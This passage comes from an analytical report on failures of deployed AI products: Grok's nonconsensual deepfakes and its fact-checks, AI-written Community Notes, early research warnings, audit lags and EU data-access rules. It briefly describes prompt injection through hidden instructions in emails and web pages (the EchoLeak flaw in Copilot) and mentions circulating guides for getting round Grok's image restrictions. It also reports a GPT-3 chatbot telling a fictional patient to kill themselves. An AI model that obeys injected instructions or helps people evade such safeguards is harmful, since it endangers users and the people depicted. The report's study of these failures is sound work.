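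xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation in January, but they didn't end the problem. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, while guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic adds that Musk's company SpaceX, in its filing for a stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

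These images were mainly the result of product decisions, since xAI had built a tool that made them when users asked. Vergnolle argues that xAI either removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, and cites a report that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In court, xAI has put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images, while other lawsuits argued that xAI itself was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Users and xAI could both bear some responsibility, since a user's crime doesn't excuse a company that made it easy to commit.

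The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act but had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of them. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect the week Vergnolle's article appeared, and Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of existing ones. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 was for an earlier case, in which the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

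Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own inquiry after reports of the images, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on the inquiry in October. In September, it had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

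### "@grok is this true?"

Many X users ask Grok to check other people's posts, especially since X opened it to people without a paid subscription in December 2024, according to DW. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A revised version of the paper lowers the count to 1,555,275, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

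The bots often disagreed. When both rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time and were opposite (one true, one false) 13.6% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, the ratings differed less sharply.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. On 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched a professional's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while professionals matched each other 64.0% of the time. In the paper's revised version, which uses 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, almost as often as professionals agreed with each other (59.3%).

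Disagreement among the human judges limits any checker's score, as it does in tests of moderation, so the result doesn't mean Grok is wrong 42% of the time. It also doesn't show that Grok is as reliable as a professional, because two checkers can agree equally often with a third and make quite different errors.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated those posts inaccurate. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions differed by party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

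Wack and Warren studied a later period, January and February 2026. They collected a tenth of the replies that tagged Grok with one of four phrases, such as "is this true", and got 47,899 of them. That implies about

47,899 × 10 / 59 ≈ 8,100

such questions a day. They had a language model, Claude, classify Grok's answers. Across the 24,439 posts with an answer, the verdict was "true" for 40.0%, "false" for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%. Grok declined to answer about the rest.

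The researchers had a Perplexity model check 600 of these cases. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% agreement in the earlier study, partly because they exclude mixed verdicts and claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve. They also show only how often one AI model agreed with another.

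Readers often can't check the answers easily. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies included a named source or a link. Another 59.8% contained vague references to reports or searches, and 9.8% had no evidence.

### Fact-checking during breaking news

Chatbots are least dependable before reliable reports exist, as tests of AI assistants on news questions also suggest. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting fact-checks (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025).

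During the same war, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The X accounts of Grok and Perplexity had also confirmed it, with Perplexity citing "multiple credible reports". Asking a second bot is therefore a weak check, because both may rely on the same false posts.

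Similar problems appeared after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The British charity Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was checking, just before it published its own articles. Some models misidentified footage from elsewhere as showing Iran or Israel. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes failures by Grok during that war, but also accurate replies that cited fact-checkers.

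The organisations tested claims that were already causing confusion, so their results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions. The results do show that the bots fail on the kind of claim people most need checked during a war. Indicator, a publication about online deception, advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news, though it suggests Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

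### AI-written notes that people must approve

X also uses language models in Community Notes, its fact-checking system, in which volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, while leaving the ratings to people. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

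An AI writer must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, for example that the links work and the notes aren't abusive. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

The calculation leaves out notes that too few people have rated. If raters find 25 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, its hit rate is 20% and it may submit 500 notes a day. At 10%, the limit is 50.

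Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for X's Community Notes team, report company figures for June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The team's AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. But only about one in ten of the posts for which this writer submitted a note displayed one.

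An outside test suggests that raters like AI notes for their tone and sources. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes 0.098 higher, and left-leaning raters gave them nearly the same advantage. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage almost disappeared:

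0.098 − 0.086 = 0.012

A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public, 13.1% compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

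A note rated helpful isn't necessarily accurate. When raters criticised a note, they marked it as incorrect about equally often whether AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. They were more likely to mark AI notes as unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the model had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study dates from before X allowed AI to write notes.

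### Publishing first or rating first

X's note writer also uses Grok models, so the two systems differ more in what happens to the text before readers see it than in the underlying AI.

| | Grok's public reply | Community Note, by AI or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | None from people | Raters with differing views |
| Typical speed | 59 seconds after the question | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok about the post |
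| Coverage of questioned posts or questions | An answer to at least 83% of questions | A displayed note on 3.3% of posts |
| Position | In the replies | Directly under the post |
| Can it confirm that a post is true? | Yes | No |

The speed and coverage figures come from Wack and Warren. For most of the posts people questioned, only Grok, of the two systems, gave readers an answer. Grok can also confirm true posts that people doubt. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the study, but X's rules prevented it from displaying any.

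Human rating offers better protection against a sudden failure. If a bad prompt made the note writer bring up South Africa under posts about baseball, volunteers would probably reject the irrelevant drafts before other readers saw them. The writer's hit rate would then fall, which would lower its daily limit. Grok's replies and image tools don't have this protection, so xAI has to prevent failures there or remove the results afterwards.

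Rating notes also depends on volunteers, and Grok may be drawing them away. In a study described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected earlier trends forward and found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could have contributed. AI writers can make up for the missing notes, but X's rules don't allow them to rate notes.

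The two systems also influence each other. X counts questions such as "@grok is this true?" when choosing which posts to offer AI note writers, so a public question can lead to a note that people have approved. In Li and Bakker's study, 2.6% of the human-written notes cited Grok. Raters still have to approve those notes, but if they trust the citation without checking it, an error in one of Grok's replies could appear in a note under the post.

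## Did research describe these failures before the products were released?

Researchers had described most of these failures before the products came out, but they seldom predicted how common each would be. Independent measurements usually appeared more than a year after release, and some products still have none.

Two papers contain many of the early warnings. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues described 21 risks. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google. In *Situating Search* (2022), Shah and Bender criticised proposals from Google to have a language model answer searches directly.

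### Dates and lags

A warning counts in this table only if it describes the failure itself, not just a general danger. A measurement counts from the month its results became public.

| Failure | Clear warning | Product release | First widely reported incident | First large outside measurement | Warning to release | Release to measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations | March 2022 | May 2024 (AI Overviews) | May 2024 | February 2026 at the earliest | 26 months | At least 21 months |
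| Prompt injection | February 2023 | November 2023 (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | June 2025 | None in real mailboxes | 9 months | None after 37 months |
| False summaries | May 2020 | October 2024 (Apple Intelligence) | December 2024 | February 2026, on Apple's model but not its notifications | 53 months | 16 months |
| Group disparities in moderation | 2018 | By January 2025 (LLM checks at Meta) | None traced to an LLM | None of Meta's own system | About 7 years | None after 23 months |
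| Lost clicks | 2023 | May 2024 (AI Overviews) | February 2025 | April 2026 (randomised) | About a year | 23 months |

Shah and Bender gave the warning about citations. Google announced AI Overviews for US users on 14 May 2024 in *Generative AI in Search*, a post by its head of search, Reid (2024). The best-known error from that month was of a different kind, because the overview that answered "How many rocks should I eat?" linked to the satirical article it took its advice from and would have passed a check of its citations. Google admitted that overviews had also misread some web pages.

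The 21-month lag depends on which product it is measured from. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured unsupported citations in four other AI search services in early 2023, more than a year before Google's launch. *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024), co-written by Jevin West, came out three months before the launch and referred readers to an article about that study. Google therefore released overviews after researchers had predicted the problem and measured it in similar products.

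For prompt injection, the table lists the warning by Greshake and colleagues about instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and the disclosure of EchoLeak, the flaw in Copilot. Researchers have since measured how often such attacks succeed against simulated agents, but those results don't show how often they succeed in people's mailboxes.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues at Google had people compare one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles they came from. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article didn't support. The study showed that a fluent summary of a news story could be false more than four years before the BBC complained to Apple. The 70% figure didn't predict Apple's error rate, because language models improved greatly before Apple's launch.

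The moderation warning concerned older classifiers, which platforms were already using. Weidinger and colleagues cite research from 2018 and 2019 in which toxicity detectors wrongly flagged text from marginalised groups more often, particularly text in African American English. Outside tests in 2025 found disparities in newer moderation services too, but not in the system Meta runs.

Neither of the two early papers clearly predicted lost clicks. Publishers raised the problem in 2023, while Google was testing AI answers, and the education company Chegg sued over it in February 2025. The Pew Research Center had browsing data from March 2025, ten months after launch. The first randomised experiment, by Agarwal and Sen, came a year later.

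### What DeepMind's researchers predicted

Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that training only on true sentences doesn't prevent false answers, which Kalai and colleagues later proved. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat" because it follows the same pattern. Weidinger and colleagues also noted that some sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times. Copilot made this kind of mistake when it gave an outdated answer about the pope.

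Some of their less obvious predictions also held up well. They warned that a true answer can be a bad one, for example if someone asks about suicide methods and the model doesn't suggest a helpline. AI Overviews often made this mistake in Common Sense Media's tests. They also explained that some stereotypes are visible only across many outputs, such as when a model writes many fantasy stories and never makes the villain a woman. AI Forensics found the same kind of pattern in how often Apple's model mentioned people's ethnicity.

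Another of their arguments is harder to test. They suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people would rely on it more. The second model makes

0.50 / 0.01 = 50

times as many mistakes. If the mistakes were equally serious, the better model would do more harm only if people acted on its answers without checking more than 50 times as often. That is possible, since few people would keep using a model that was wrong half the time. But nobody has measured how reliance grows with accuracy.

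The researchers marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". A risk could be marked as observed even if nobody had been hurt. Their example of harmful medical advice was a test in which practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a made-up patient should kill themselves, and it replied, "I think you should." They marked all three misinformation risks as observed. They marked all four kinds of malicious use as anticipated, including cheaper disinformation campaigns and more convincing scams.

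They were vaguest about their broadest fears, that misinformation at scale could erode trust in shared information and undermine democratic decisions. They didn't say how large an effect to expect or how to detect it. No study has shown that AI answers in search or messaging have had such effects. The experiments on opinions measured people's views on particular topics, not their trust in shared information.

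The list also had gaps. It didn't include prompt injection, and its closest entry to lost clicks was "undermining creative economies", which could cover many kinds of lost income for writers. The researchers had finished their review in summer 2021 and deliberately left out risks that depend on specific applications, so the list was more useful to researchers in general than to a team about to release a search or email product. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of AI risks, used their classification as its starting point, partly because it and related papers were among the most cited.

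### What Shah and Bender predicted about search

Shah and Bender, both at the University of Washington, made more specific predictions because they were responding to actual proposals. In 2021, researchers at Google described a search engine that would answer like an expert, and the company presented two language models, LaMDA and MUM, as steps toward such answers. MIT Technology Review (2022) covered their criticism in March of that year, so the debate was public two years before Google released AI Overviews.

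One of their examples is a person who searches for help avoiding eviction. The relevant pages come from governments, charities and predatory companies. A list of links shows this range, but a single answer may combine the pages and hide who wrote them. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues raised a similar concern about undisclosed interests.

Another example is a search for a 24-hour nurse advice line. In the United States, the right number depends on the caller's insurance. A friend of Bender's wasted a long time on hold for a nurse line that didn't cover their plan, according to an interview published by the University of Washington (2022). Shah and Bender expected a language model to give something that looked like a phone number and perhaps link to a different page. Scammers who plant false customer service numbers also rely on the user getting a number without the context needed to judge it.

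Shah and Bender also warned that a direct answer can make a question's false premise seem true. In 2021, a Google search for the ugliest language in India had returned "Kannada", which millions of people speak. Common Sense Media later found the same problem in overviews, which corrected false premises only about half the time.

Shah and Bender's prediction about citations is harder to judge. They said the design wouldn't ensure that the cited page supported the text, so even one unsupported claim would prove them right. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked, which is far better than a reader of *Situating Search* might have expected. Systems that fetch pages before writing an answer still make this error, but they are less prone to it than the systems Shah and Bender had in mind.

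They were too pessimistic in at least one respect. They thought an artificial agent would need "science-fiction level advances" to replace a human specialist who asks about the caller's insurance before answering. Chatbots can now ask such questions, though many AI answers still come without them.

Shah and Bender expected companies to go ahead anyway and listed safeguards. They wanted search systems to be open about their limitations, their sources, the economic interests behind the results and the ways users could report bias. Google's warning that overviews can make mistakes partly meets the demand for openness about limitations. But Google doesn't publish its rules for when an overview appears, which falls short of the general openness they wanted.

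### What did AI researchers study instead?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. It reports 9,439 papers on generative AI, including 1,178 on safety and reliability.

A language model sorted the safety papers into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. Company research was most influential in two categories, model alignment and testing, which mostly deal with models before release. Universities had more influence in research on ethics and bias. When several institutions had worked on a paper, each was credited with a share of it based on its number of authors, which reduced the totals to 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

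The researchers then searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with risks in use:

| Area | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | Disinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | Finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, factual error | 28 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour | Sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 | 6 |
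| Commerce | Marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure | Audits, model cards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | Copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 |

The reported totals are 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% and 4% of each group's generative AI papers. The rows add up to slightly more, perhaps because some papers belong in two areas. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering.

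These percentages count papers by topic, whether or not they studied a released product. A laboratory experiment on hallucinations counts, but a study of prompt injection in a real mailbox might be missed because the search words don't include "prompt injection". Strauss and colleagues also had two AI models examine the papers on testing. By that rough count, only 15–35% dealt substantially with systems in use, but the models left many papers unclassified.

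The method could also miss the audits most relevant here. The title and abstract of the study by Xu and colleagues contain none of the terms that Strauss's team used to find generative AI papers, such as "language model" or "LLM". Xu and colleagues' university wasn't in the sample either, so a later cutoff alone would not have added their audit to the count.

The report's stated total of 9,439 papers also doesn't match its own breakdown, which lists 6,104 university and 2,157 company papers under "all generative AI", or 8,261 together. The difference is exactly the 1,178 safety papers, so either the breakdown has a misleading label or the total counts the safety papers twice. Neither error would change the main finding, since safety papers make up 12% of the larger total and 14% of the smaller one.

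Strauss and colleagues work for a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, and they use the results to argue for it. A shortage of published papers also doesn't prove that companies neglect these risks, because they may keep their research private, though the public can't learn from it then. A later peer-reviewed version (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) covers the same papers and dates, so it doesn't show whether the many audits in 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap.

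### Why outside measurement takes so long

Companies can sample questions at random from their logs, but outsiders usually have to invent questions or take them from lists. Xu's team used trending searches because it couldn't see what people typed on an ordinary day. Strauss and colleagues note that companies also keep safety incident reports and internal test results private.

Collecting the answers is difficult too. Google regularly changes the code of its results page, so Xu and colleagues' program couldn't rely on a fixed label to find an overview. Instead, it looked for the small AI Overview icon, checked the text beside it and clicked "Show more" to reveal the full answer. It also typed one character at a time with irregular pauses, to imitate a person. If Google still asked it to prove it was human, the program tried again later, up to 20 times.

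Terms of service often forbid automated data collection, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal claims. Strauss and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and for companies that share data.

Even a successful audit can quickly become outdated. Google says it made more than a dozen technical changes to overviews in the weeks after launch. Repeated searches also return different answers, so researchers need many searches to tell a real improvement from chance.

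These obstacles don't fully explain the 21-month lag. Liu, Zhang and Liang had audited the earlier services soon after they appeared. A similar team could probably have checked a few thousand overviews in 2024. An experiment on clicks was harder for outsiders. Agarwal and Sen needed a browser extension to control who saw an overview, whereas Google could have turned overviews off for some users.

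### What EU law now offers researchers

The Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at non-profits, can request publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request other data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to public health, elections or media pluralism.

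To be vetted, applicants must belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They must also have no commercial ties, according to UKE's *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

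The Commission adopted the system's detailed rules only in July 2025, and regulators began assessing applications that October (Medienrat, 2025). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. With Google's own data, such a study could cover far more searches than Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

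ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must then assess and reduce its service's risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but people also use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. The route for public data may also be of limited use, because most chatbot answers appear only in private conversations.

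The duties are even less likely to help with email and notifications. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. A phone that summarises private messages isn't a search engine or a social platform. Even where a company clearly has a duty to assess risks, it may assess them badly. X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports.

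### Could the companies have found these failures first?

Google says it tested AI Overviews thoroughly but couldn't foresee everything people would ask. Before the launch, it had testers try to provoke bad answers, evaluated typical searches and tried the feature on a share of real traffic. In a later document, Google adds that it used its search quality raters and side-by-side comparisons. Neither account includes test results that outsiders could check.

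The argument is convincing for rare failures. According to Google, practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and anyone can compare that claim with Google Trends. If a type of failure occurs once in a million answers, a test of 100,000 answers has only a

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

or 10% chance of finding even one. A release to millions of people will find many.

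The defence that errors were unforeseeable is much less convincing for common failures. If 9% of answers to some type of question are wrong, a test of 100 such answers will almost certainly find at least one error. Most of the overviews in Xu's audit contained an unsupported claim, so a company that checked citations before launch would probably have noticed the problem. It may have decided that the benefits outweighed the errors, but that is a different defence.

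Google also said that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique searches. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, not false ones, so it could be correct even at an error rate of 9%, or 630,000 wrong answers in seven million overviews. Google compared the accuracy of overviews with that of featured snippets, the short extracts it had long placed above some results, but gave no figure for either.

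A gradual release can limit the harm from failures that testing misses, provided the company learns enough at each stage. Google's AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 by 2025, according to figures cited by Xu and colleagues. This expansion happened before the first randomised study of their effect on clicks became public. Google's trial on a share of search traffic could have measured that effect before the US launch, if the company compared those searches with similar ones without overviews. In May 2024, Google told the public that the clicks were of "higher quality", but not how many there were.
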